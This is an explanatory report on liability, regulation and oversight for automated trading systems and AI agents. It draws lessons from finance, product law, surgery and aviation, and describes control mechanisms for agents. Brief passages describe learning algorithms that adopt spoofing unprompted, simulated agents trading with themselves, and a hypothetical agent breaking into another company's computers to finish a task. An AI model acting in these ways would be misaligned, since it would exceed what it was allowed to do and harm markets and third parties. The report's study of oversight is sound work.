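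When software has failed, the firm has usually paid. The SEC required Knight to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant. Lofchie's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* describes a $12.5 million penalty on a firm with weak controls against mistaken orders.

The Wedbush case came closer to holding individuals accountable for automated trading. Wedbush gave thousands of essentially anonymous overseas traders access to the market without proper safeguards. It admitted wrongdoing and paid $2.44 million, and the SEC also charged two executives. One knew what the rule required and should have known that the firm did not comply. The other did too little after exchanges asked about possible violations. Both were accountable for neglecting the controls, regardless of who or what placed the orders.

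### Registering the people who design algorithms

Since January 2017, FINRA has required some people who work on trading algorithms at US brokers to pass an exam and register as securities traders. *Regulatory Notice 16-21* applies this requirement to anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithm, and to anyone who supervises that work day to day. A lead developer must register, but a junior member of the team usually doesn't have to.

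FINRA's rule would have covered the main developers of a router like Knight's, because the router split large orders into smaller ones. It would not have covered the technician who failed to install the new code on the eighth server, because FINRA does not count installing an algorithm as designing it.

A broker that buys a finished algorithm does not have to register the outside designer, but the employee who monitors the algorithm must be registered, and the broker remains responsible for what the algorithm does. The same would apply to an AI agent that places orders using a rented model. The people who trained the model would not have to register, although they may understand its behaviour better than anyone at the broker.

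Registering developers of trading software gives FINRA a named person to question or discipline. The registration exam gives developers a basic knowledge of the rules but does not test whether their code works. Firms have received the best-known penalties for faulty trading software, so there is little evidence that registering developers has prevented malfunctions.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

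Britain's Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Each firm must give its regulator a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred if it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Under related rules, firms have had to check each year that the staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

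In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. The bank's move to a new computer system in 2018 had locked many customers out of their accounts, and the regulator found that he had not done enough to check that the bank's main supplier was ready. The case involved a botched installation rather than wrong automated decisions, but the same reasoning could apply to a manager who let an AI agent start work relying on a supplier's assurances.

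Regulators fined Citigroup itself for its mistaken basket of orders. Under the regime, a manager who took every reasonable step is not liable, so there may be no individual to blame for an unforeseeable fault. The firm can still be accountable, and everyone can at least see from the statement of responsibilities who should have been watching the system. Naming a manager could also save time during an incident if that manager has the authority to switch the system off.

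### When is a product defective?

Product-safety law relies more on strict liability, a duty to compensate for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. US law generally recognises three types of defect:

- **Manufacturing.** One unit differs from the intended design, such as a car with a badly welded seat. The maker is liable however careful it was.
- **Design.** Every unit has the same weakness. In many states the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Other states also ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
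- **Warning.** The maker did not give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

Copies of software are normally identical, so most software faults are design defects. Suppose a $300 sensor would prevent $500 worth of injuries, on average, over a driverless car's life. A court that weighs costs against benefits would probably find a car without the sensor defective. If the sensor would prevent only $100 worth of injuries, the design would probably pass, and a person hurt by the car would get nothing. So for design defects, "strict" liability is often close to a test of whether the maker was careless.

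It is uncertain how much this liability improves safety. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that makers of widely sold products already have to satisfy regulators and keep their customers. It cites studies of several such products in which liability seemed to add little to safety. Liability could have a larger effect on software that no regulator checks.

### The EU's new rules

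The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules covered those placed on the market before it, so neither applied to products placed on the market that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by extending the new rules to include that date.

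A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after it is sold. A company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts can take a recall into account, but neither a recall nor a better later version is enough by itself to prove a defect. A company therefore has less reason to delay a fix for fear of losing a lawsuit.

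Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist in the EU. The cyclist has to prove the injury, a defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several steps:

1. The cyclist presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a video of the crash.
2. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as driving records and test results, in a form the cyclist can understand. It must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
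3. If the maker does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the car was defective. It does the same if the car broke a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if defects of that kind typically cause such injuries.
5. If the case is still too technically complex to prove, the cyclist need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The cyclist does not have to explain how the AI works.

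The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and good records make this easier. Kierans and colleagues use case studies from fields including nuclear energy and aviation to argue that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible AI developers.

A maker can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software under its control, including an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The maker keeps control for as long as it can send updates. It therefore could not use this defence for a fault like Waymo's school-bus error, which arrived in a software release, even if the cars had been safe when they went into service.

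A maker can still avoid liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because the maker of a learning system might argue that nobody could have predicted what the system did. But the directive also makes companies responsible for products designed to develop unexpected behaviour, so courts will have to decide how to reconcile that rule with the defence. Member states can remove the defence for particular types of product.

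### What the EU rules leave out

The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It largely excludes property and data used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, which US product liability law also usually excludes. An investor who sold shares too cheaply because of another firm's faulty algorithm could not claim under the directive, and neither could a customer whose AI agent paid $140 for a kettle.

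A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to deal with other gaps in the law on harm from AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), so national law governs many claims for such harm.

The product rules also depend on national law, because a person generally cannot sue a company under an EU directive alone. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had adopted its legislation by June 2026. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

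Britain may also start treating software and AI systems as products. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed this in October 2026. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### Algorithms that break rules nobody told them to break

Laws against market abuse often depend on what a trader intended. In US futures markets, for example, spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia in the first US criminal trial for spoofing. The programmer who wrote his trading software testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as a decoy, so Coscia's instructions were evidence of his intent.

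A learning algorithm could adopt the same tactic without being told to. If its developers reward it for profit, and it finds that placing and cancelling large orders moves prices in its favour, it will do so more often. Azzutti argues that rules based on intent fit such algorithms badly. AI agents in the TradeGauntlet simulation showed similar behaviour on a small scale, sometimes trading with themselves without being instructed to. A rule based on intent may even reward a firm for not looking closely at how its algorithm makes money.

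One reply is to judge trading by its effect. EU regulators can penalise orders that give a misleading picture of supply or demand without proving intent, although criminal charges still require it. But honest traders also cancel orders when prices change, so a rule based on effects can penalise people who did nothing wrong.

Regulators can also punish weak controls, as the SEC does under the Market Access Rule. The SEC didn't have to show that anyone at Knight meant to disrupt the market. This approach works better for learning algorithms because it concerns what the firm did before trading began. A firm with good controls could still escape punishment if its algorithm learned to manipulate prices in a way the controls did not cover.

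### Losses larger than a firm can pay

Yesha Yadav, a law professor, argues in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that a trading firm can cause losses far larger than it can pay. Markets are so closely linked that a firm's error can spread to investors it has never dealt with. Knight needed a $400 million rescue from other investors within days of its malfunction just to survive its own losses.

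Limited funds also weaken a firm's reason to be careful. Suppose a firm has $50 million, and each year there is a 1% chance that its software will cost other people $5 billion. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $2 million a year. The expected harm is $50 million a year, so the safeguard is worth having. But the firm can lose no more than its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year, and it saves money by going without the safeguard.

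A regulator could require the firm to hold more capital. The safeguard would pay for itself once the firm had more than $200 million to lose. That would correct the incentive in this example, but the victims of a $5 billion failure would still recover only 4% of their losses. Higher capital requirements could also drive out small firms, including careful ones.

Insurance could cover more of the loss. An insurer that covered the full $5 billion would charge a firm without the safeguard at least $50 million a year, so buying the safeguard would be much cheaper. The firm has this incentive only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place. Insurance also depends on customers having accidents at different times. If 20 firms rent the same AI model and it fails, all 20 may claim on the same day.

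Insurance helps victims more if they can claim directly from the insurer. *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* (Mondaq) reports that an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, gives people harmed by AI systems the right to do so.

A third option is a shared fund. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear power company buys private insurance, and the whole industry contributes if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. The total available is roughly $16 billion. The EU directive lets countries set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot collect because the responsible company is insolvent or no longer exists.

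A shared fund can weaken the incentive to be careful. If 100 firms split every loss equally, the one at fault pays only 1%. Charging riskier firms more would help, but someone would have to measure the risk of each firm's software before it failed.

### Harm with several causes

Automated systems can contribute to harm even when none of them is defective. In the Flash Crash, the main trading programs worked as their owners intended, but their interactions helped prices collapse.

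The EU directive deals with part of this problem. It requires courts to consider how a product will foreseeably interact with others, such as a smoke alarm and an electronic lock on the same home network. If a network failure causes the lock to trap someone in a fire, the court could find the lock defective for not handling a lost connection safely. When several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves.

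That helps only after the victim has established that each company is liable. Suppose a court knows that one of three systems caused an injury, with equal odds for each. If the victim must show a more than 50% chance that a particular company's system was responsible, the victim would lose against all three companies, because the chance for each is only one in three. The court could use detailed logs to identify the system responsible. Logs would help less if each system behaved reasonably on its own and the three did harm only in combination, because the logs might then contain no evidence of a defect.

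### US proposals for AI developers

Several US proposals would make it easier to sue AI developers. They differ mainly in what the injured person would have to show:

| Proposal | Basis for the developer's liability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Defective design, failure to warn, a broken express warranty, or strict liability | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Negligence, strict liability or a broken warranty | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
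| Strict liability model bill for states | Catastrophic harm caused by one of the most advanced AI models | Template published in July 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | A model's unintended action against a third party | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act stays closest to existing product law. Anyone claiming a design defect would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A company that only used the AI system could often leave the case if the developer was available and solvent.

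Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would remove the need to prove an alternative design if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable". According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would also cover financial harm, so it could apply to losses that product liability law usually excludes. Blackburn had not formally introduced the bill by 24 March 2026.

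According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives back the draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers to finish a task, that company might be able to hold the developer liable without identifying a defect in the model. The case of the $140 kettle would probably fall outside this part of the draft, because the person who lost money was the agent's own user. Courts would also need to know whose intentions count, since a developer, a business customer and a user may each want the model to do something different.

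The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, goes furthest in its model bill for states. Victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The bill would also void contracts that make other companies cover the developer's liability. The institute's second model bill is closer to the EU approach. It would treat the most advanced models as products, and courts would consider a developer's testing, security and human control mechanisms when deciding whether a model was defective.

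Senator Cynthia Lummis took the opposite approach in her RISE Act of June 2025. It would give developers some protection from lawsuits if they published how they trained their models and what the models were designed to do, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The published information could help doctors or other professionals choose an AI system more carefully, but the legal protection would move some of the cost of the system's mistakes onto them or the people they serve.

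## What happened when oversight practices moved between sectors before?

Practices borrowed from another sector have a mixed record. Deaths fell by nearly half when eight hospitals adopted a surgical checklist inspired by aviation, but 101 hospitals in Ontario saw no clear improvement when they did the same. The US regulator for consumer finance began as a proposal to copy product-safety regulation, and Congress left out the proposal's most ambitious power. Borrowing seems to work less well when the new sector copies a practice's form without the authority, data or habits that supported it.

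### Product safety to consumer finance

Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission in her 2007 article *Unsafe at Any Rate*. She wrote that Americans could refinance with a mortgage that gave them a one-in-five chance of losing their home, but could not buy a toaster with the same chance of burning it down. She blamed divided regulation. In 2005, companies with no federal supervision issued 52% of subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit). Bank regulators cared mainly about the stability of banks, and a lender that disliked its regulator could often reorganise to get a different one.

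Warren modeled her proposed commission on the CPSC. It would collect data on financial products, set guidelines for disclosure, review new products and make lenders change dangerous ones before selling them. This would have given it more power over financial products than the CPSC had over consumer goods. The law professor Katherine Porter pointed out in *Considering a Financial Product Safety Commission* (2009), a set of responses to the proposal, that the CPSC does not test or certify products before sale.

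Porter also doubted that the harm from loans was similar enough to the harm from household products. An exploding toaster causes a fire in anyone's kitchen. When a mortgage becomes unaffordable, one family loses its home and another copes by taking a second job. Hospitals keep records of injuries from household products, but nobody kept comparable records for loans. She preferred to copy the FDA, which weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects. Lenders would run trials of new credit products, and the regulator would use the results to recommend who should use them and for what.

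Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 without the power to review products before sale. *The CFPB's Demise* (Whitesell, 2025) traces how that power was dropped. In June 2009 the Treasury replaced it with a weaker proposal, which would have let the agency require banks to offer a simple "plain vanilla" version of a product before a complicated one. That September, the chairman of the House committee handling the bill dropped this requirement too (The Washington Times, 2009).

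The bureau got the power to write rules, examine firms and act against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. This made it more like the real CPSC, which mostly acts after a product is on sale, than like the agency Warren had described.

The drop in overdraft fees, which banks charge customers who spend more than they have, is one sign of its influence. Banks' revenue from these fees fell from almost $12 billion in 2019 to $5.8 billion in 2023. Whitesell attributes much of the decline to a few banks that cut or ended the fees under the bureau's scrutiny. That is plausible, but many households also had more cash during the pandemic, and there is no comparison group of banks that escaped scrutiny. In December 2024 the bureau capped most overdraft fees at $5, but Congress voted to strike down the cap the following spring.

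The CFPB has since become much less active. It has lost nearly 30% of its staff since September 2024, according to FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*. In the year to June 2026, it started one public enforcement action, ended 16 orders and closed about 40% of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). The bureau says it now focuses on cases with identifiable victims and measurable losses.

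In June 2026 an appeals court blocked the Trump administration's attempt to dismiss nearly two-thirds of the CFPB's staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The bureau and its union then agreed to pause the dispute until the Senate confirms a new director. The Senate had not voted by October (National Law Review, *CFPB Won’t Force Employees to Move to D.C., The American Banker Reports*).

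Congress had tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by funding it from the Federal Reserve's earnings instead of the annual budget. This shielded the bureau from Congress but not from its own leadership, because the director has to request the money. The acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request more, arguing that the Federal Reserve was making a loss and so had no earnings to share. Three district courts have rejected that reading of the law, according to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026).

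We can learn little from this history about whether product-safety methods suit finance, because nobody tried the main one. We can learn more about how much a borrowed practice depends on the institution that runs it. A hard limit in a broker's software keeps rejecting orders when the regulator is short of staff, but a regulator that loses examiners can inspect fewer banks.

### Aviation to surgery

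Pilots run through checklists before take-off because even experts forget routine steps. The World Health Organization adapted the idea for surgery with a 19-item checklist. The surgical team stops to go through it before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Among other things, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves and count the instruments.

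Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals between October 2007 and September 2008. The hospitals included ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania. The researchers recorded outcomes for one group of patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and for another group afterwards.

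The results led hospitals around the world to adopt the checklist, and Ontario made it a province-wide policy. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked every acute care hospital in the province when it had started using the checklist, then used health records to compare the three months before that date with three months after.

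| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Size before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | About 109,000 and 106,000 procedures |
| Death rate | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complication rate | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The changes in Ontario could have been due to chance, but the study was large enough to detect an effect like the one found in the eight hospitals in 2009. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion, Ontario would have had about 400 in the second period instead of nearly 700. The 2009 result is based on far fewer deaths, roughly 56 before the checklist and 32 after. The Ontario data are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, so a modest benefit there remains possible.

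Researchers have offered several explanations for the difference, including that Ontario's surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted that hospitals used the checklist as fully as they claimed (*Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist, 2014). *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* found the same problem there, with compliance varying between surgical specialties. Poor compliance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the eight hospitals improved without completing every item either.

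The checklist may also have mattered less than the effort that came with it. The eight hospitals were taking part in a research project, and their staff knew the results were being watched. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate over whether the improvement came from the checklist or from a change in culture, such as nurses becoming more willing to speak up. A provincial order to use the form can't make a nurse comfortable interrupting a surgeon. Three months may have been too short for such habits to change.

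Ontario may also have had less room to improve. Its complication rate before the checklist was about a third of the rate in the eight hospitals, though the two studies counted complications differently. A study from a Chilean hospital, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, suggests that the checklist may help most where care has not yet reached a high standard. But that hospital had high standards for Chile, and its patients still had almost 30% lower odds of dying after the checklist was introduced.

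The original study may also have overstated the checklist's benefit, because a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of other improvements made in the same period. Ontario's study had the same weakness, which should have inflated its result too, but it covered nearly every hospital in the province instead of a selected few. Later research has not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that outcomes improved in some and not in others.

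Finance has had the same compliance problem. At Knight Capital, the chief executive's signature did not prove that the firm's controls worked. A company that requires staff to complete a checklist before starting an AI agent should sometimes watch them do it, or plant an error and see whether they find it.

### Aviation to trading

In *Flying by the seat of their pants*, Baxter and Cartlidge (2013) asked what high-frequency trading could learn from aviation. They started from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on how automation makes the work left to people harder. People who have lost practice at routine tasks must take over when the machine fails in an unusual situation.

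Air traffic controllers work short shifts at their displays because people struggle to watch an unchanging screen for more than about half an hour. Baxter and Cartlidge concluded that shorter shifts would not be enough for traders, since even a fresh trader can't follow individual trades. A person needs 150 to 200 milliseconds to react to a simple light or sound, while a trade could take 10 millionths of a second, so at least 15,000 trades could happen one after another before the person reacts.

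They found other practices more promising. The table compares these practices with what regulators later did. Several of the changes were already under discussion in 2013, after the Flash Crash and Knight's losses, so aviation may have had little influence on them.

| Practice in aviation | Equivalent in trading | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment can shut down a faulty part by itself | A kill switch for one firm's system | EU rules require one; the US Market Access Rule does not mention it |
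| Pilots and controllers coordinate larger decisions | People help decide whether to close a market | US market-wide halts start automatically at set thresholds |
| Regulators require evidence that software is safe | Proof of testing, or a certificate, for each algorithm | EU firms must test their algorithms but authorise them themselves |
| Flight recorders | A full record of orders and who placed them | US brokers began reporting to a shared audit trail in 2020 |
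| Aircraft queue and keep their distance | A minimum time before a trader can cancel an order | Neither the US nor the EU made this a general rule |
| Accident investigators are independent of the regulator | Outside investigation of market failures | The SEC still investigates failures in markets it regulates |

On market halts, regulators did roughly the opposite of what Baxter and Cartlidge advised, probably for good reason. A pilot with an engine problem often has several minutes to talk to the controller, but there may not be that much time when a market is falling. Even the manual futures halts of March 2020 took about a minute each.

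Aviation's certification process was hard to copy in trading because the two industries change at different speeds. Engineers conceived one aircraft data link in 1975, and it became mandatory for some European flights only in 2005. Trading firms were introducing new algorithms every few weeks. Even if outside certification took only six months, a firm would have replaced the algorithm several times before the certificate arrived.

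The case for borrowing may be strongest for independent investigation, which trading has not adopted. In Britain, one body investigates air accidents and another regulates the airlines, so investigators are free to criticise the regulator. The US market regulators, the SEC and CFTC, examined the Flash Crash themselves, and critics called their report late and inaccurate. Baxter and Cartlidge's account of Knight shows how easily people can learn the wrong lesson without a full investigation. They thought the most likely explanation was that Knight had released its test software by mistake. Later that year, the SEC's order traced the losses to the forgotten Power Peg code. The first explanation would lead a firm to separate testing from live trading, and the second to delete old code.

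### Reporting mistakes without blame

Investigators can learn from near misses as well as accidents, if people report them. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons.

A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can generally avoid a penalty, which gives pilots a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. The FAA can still record the violation, and the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A separate agency, which has no power to punish pilots, reads the reports.

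Health care copied part of this. A 2005 US law lets hospitals send reports of mistakes to outside safety organisations and keeps most of those reports out of lawsuits. But in 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that, despite this protection, hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm suffered in hospital by patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

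Fear of blame was one obstacle, but hospital managers also said that, for 62% of all the harmful events, staff had not thought of the event as something to report. Pilots can more easily tell what to report, since flying at the wrong altitude breaks a clear rule, whereas a patient might get an infection after surgery even with perfect care. People who oversee automated systems can also have trouble recognizing what to report, as Knight's staff did with the early error emails.

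### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Two US states have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for large developers.

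These laws are closer to the CPSC's 24-hour reporting rule than to aviation's system. The company must report to a state that can fine it, and reporting gives it no general protection from penalties. California does exempt the reports from public-records requests and protect employees who raise concerns. Its emergency services office will also publish anonymised summaries each year. These could spread lessons as NASA's do, though once a year is slow for software that changes every few weeks.

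Neither deadline can limit the harm from a first incident that unfolds in minutes, as it did at Knight, but a report can still protect other companies that use the same model. Suppose a fault affects one more company each day until the state issues a warning. If the state warns everyone as soon as it receives the report, New York's deadline would spare 12 companies that California's ordinary deadline would not. If the state takes a month to read the report, the shorter deadline helps much less, and the developer will have had less time to investigate. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would avoid most of this conflict between speed and detail.

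Both laws cover severe incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that leads to a death. They normally wouldn't cover a refund agent that pays the wrong customers. They also wouldn't cover most near misses, though much of what aviation learns from its reports comes from near misses.

Reporting also depends on companies being willing to look for problems and admit them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found that 15 already have commercial technology behind them. Those 15 are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates. Radar often provides separate evidence of a pilot's mistake, but a company's internal logs may be the only evidence of what its AI agent did.

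### Objections to borrowing from other sectors

The most detailed recent review of such comparisons concerns nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, examined 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison make several objections:

- Nuclear weapons are one narrow technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy.
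- AI is digital, so inspectors would find it harder to detect than a nuclear plant.
- Private companies do much of the research.
- Experts disagree about the risks of AI.
- AI changes quickly and in ways that are hard to predict.

Most of these objections also apply to borrowing from finance or product safety. A recall works best when a product stays the same long enough for someone to study it, and a trading limit needs one quantity that tracks the harm. An AI agent may book travel in the morning and edit software in the afternoon, so a single limit would not suit both tasks.

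Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when two fields differ. It can supply concepts, help people avoid approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. People designing rules for AI can learn from that failure even if they don't think AI resembles nuclear weapons.

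This argument supports studying other sectors more strongly than it supports copying their rules. Hatz accepts that direct transfer needs a closer similarity than these other uses do. The review also excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so it probably includes more authors who found something worth borrowing than authors who found nothing.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point to aviation and clinical trials as fields where mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting keep information reliable when private incentives would not. Their own evidence about AI comes from a simulation, which they describe as a way to generate hypotheses. Whether the same measures would improve real-world information about AI is still untested.

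### What made some transfers work better

Results were better when people copied the activity that prevents harm and not just its paperwork. The surgical checklist probably helps when a team stops and talks, but a ticked form does not prove that the team did so. Pilots report mistakes partly because reporting protects them. A law that only requires reports does not offer that protection, so it depends on fines or the company's goodwill.

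A borrowed practice also has to fit the speed of its new setting. Automatic halts suited trading better than halts ordered by people, and months of outside certification would not have suited algorithms that are used for only a few weeks. Where people must apply the practice, they need lasting authority and funding, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has struggled to keep.

It also helps if someone can measure the harm. Urbach and colleagues could measure the checklist's effect because hospitals record deaths. Porter complained that nobody collected the equivalent figures for loans, and a business that does not count its AI agent's mistakes would have the same problem.

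These conditions are tentative because they come from four well-known transfers, and only surgery has large studies of what happened to people before and after. The two main studies disagree. Other transfers may have worked so well that nobody now thinks of them as borrowed, or failed so early that nobody wrote about them. A regulator could get better evidence by introducing a borrowed practice at randomly chosen firms a year before the rest and comparing the harm in the two groups.

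## What carries over to AI agents that act for businesses and consumers?

Limits on what an AI agent can spend carry over well from trading, because the company that runs the agent can impose them by itself. Trading halts are harder to copy because someone must be able to stop every agent involved, which is possible inside one company or on one marketplace but not across the open internet. Many harms that agents can cause also have no price, so there may be no obvious number to limit.

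### Proposals that borrow from finance

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out a detailed plan for agents to deal with one another inside a controlled market, with rules that make them easier to oversee. The plan responds to a concern that many specialised agents working together could do things that none of them can do alone.

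The market's circuit breakers would have several levels. Software would monitor the market for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of resources. It would first raise the cost of transactions or limit how often particular agents could act. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential agent activity until overseers understood what was happening.

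The milder steps resemble price bands on single shares. The full pause resembles a market-wide halt, except that someone would have to decide beforehand which activity was essential. Choosing a trigger would also be difficult, because a sudden rise in transactions could come from agents buying holiday presents.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes other systems that would operate outside the agents. It compares them to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without retraining drivers. The table lists the main mechanisms from both papers with their closest counterparts in finance.

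| Mechanism | How it would work | Counterpart in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | Agents pay a tiny charge for each interaction, so flooding others with requests costs money | Taxes that economists have proposed to discourage rapid trading |
| Deposit | An agent puts up money before a high-stakes task and forfeits it for malicious or negligent conduct | Collateral for a loan |
| Tamper-evident log | Each entry contains a code based on the previous one, which exposes later changes | The audit trail of US share orders |
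| Identity binding | A record links the agent to a person or company | A bank's identity checks on new customers |
| Agent channel | A service handles agents separately and can shut them out while people keep using it | Payment companies' separate systems for card data |
| Oversight layer | Software flags an unusual action so that a person or another program can reject it | A bank's freeze on a suspicious account |
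| Incident reporting | People and agents report harmful events they cause or see | Whistleblower programmes |
| Rollback | Someone voids or reverses what the agent did | Reversal of a fraudulent card payment |

An agent channel would make it possible to halt agents without halting human users, just as South Korea's sidecar halts only computer-driven trades. The halt would affect only agents that used the channel. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting agents to it by offering faster access and fewer restrictions than the ordinary website.

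### Identifying agents and undoing their actions

Identity binding means verifying which person or company is responsible for an agent, then attaching that identity to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it when necessary, much as internet providers share customer details in criminal investigations.

Chan and colleagues also propose an ID for each running copy of an agent. Two customers may use the same AI model with different instructions and tools, so one copy can go wrong while the other works properly. With separate IDs, a marketplace could block only the faulty copy. The EU's trading rules require firms to trace orders for the same reason.

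An ID establishes who is responsible for an agent but not whether the agent is safe. Certificates could cover safety, but they are only as reliable as the body that issues them. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that websites certified for their privacy practices by the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

Rollbacks can undo some payments and changes to a company's records, but they can create moral hazard by giving the company less reason to prevent its agent's mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest making users pay an insurance premium or part of each loss. If a company had to cover the first $20 of every wrong payment, an agent that made 500 such payments a month would cost it $10,000, so it would still have a reason to supervise the agent.

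A company can benefit from rollbacks and oversight layers even if nobody else adopts them, but an ID is useful only when other companies recognise it. Tomašev and colleagues add that safety checks take time and computing power, so agents that run them may lose business to agents that don't, unless the market rewards or requires the checks.

### Who could operate each control?

Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, distinguish between settings where one organisation controls all the agents, where several organisations share agreed rules, and where nobody governs the whole system. The setting largely determines who can use each control.

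| Control | One organisation | Several with agreed rules | Nobody governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | The organisation | Each organisation for its own agents, and the marketplace for everyone | Each organisation for its own agents |
| Halts | The organisation | The marketplace can pause everyone on it | Each organisation can stop only its own agents |
| Delays | The organisation can hold back any order | The marketplace can delay all orders equally | An organisation can delay its own orders but may lose out to faster buyers |
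| Audit logs | The organisation can keep one complete record | Organisations can combine their records in a shared log | Each organisation has its own part, and the rest depends on voluntary standards |

A company can misjudge which setting it is in. It may build a customer-service agent assuming that customers are people, and then some customers start sending their own agents. The company then controls only one of the two agents in those conversations.

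### One company with five purchasing agents

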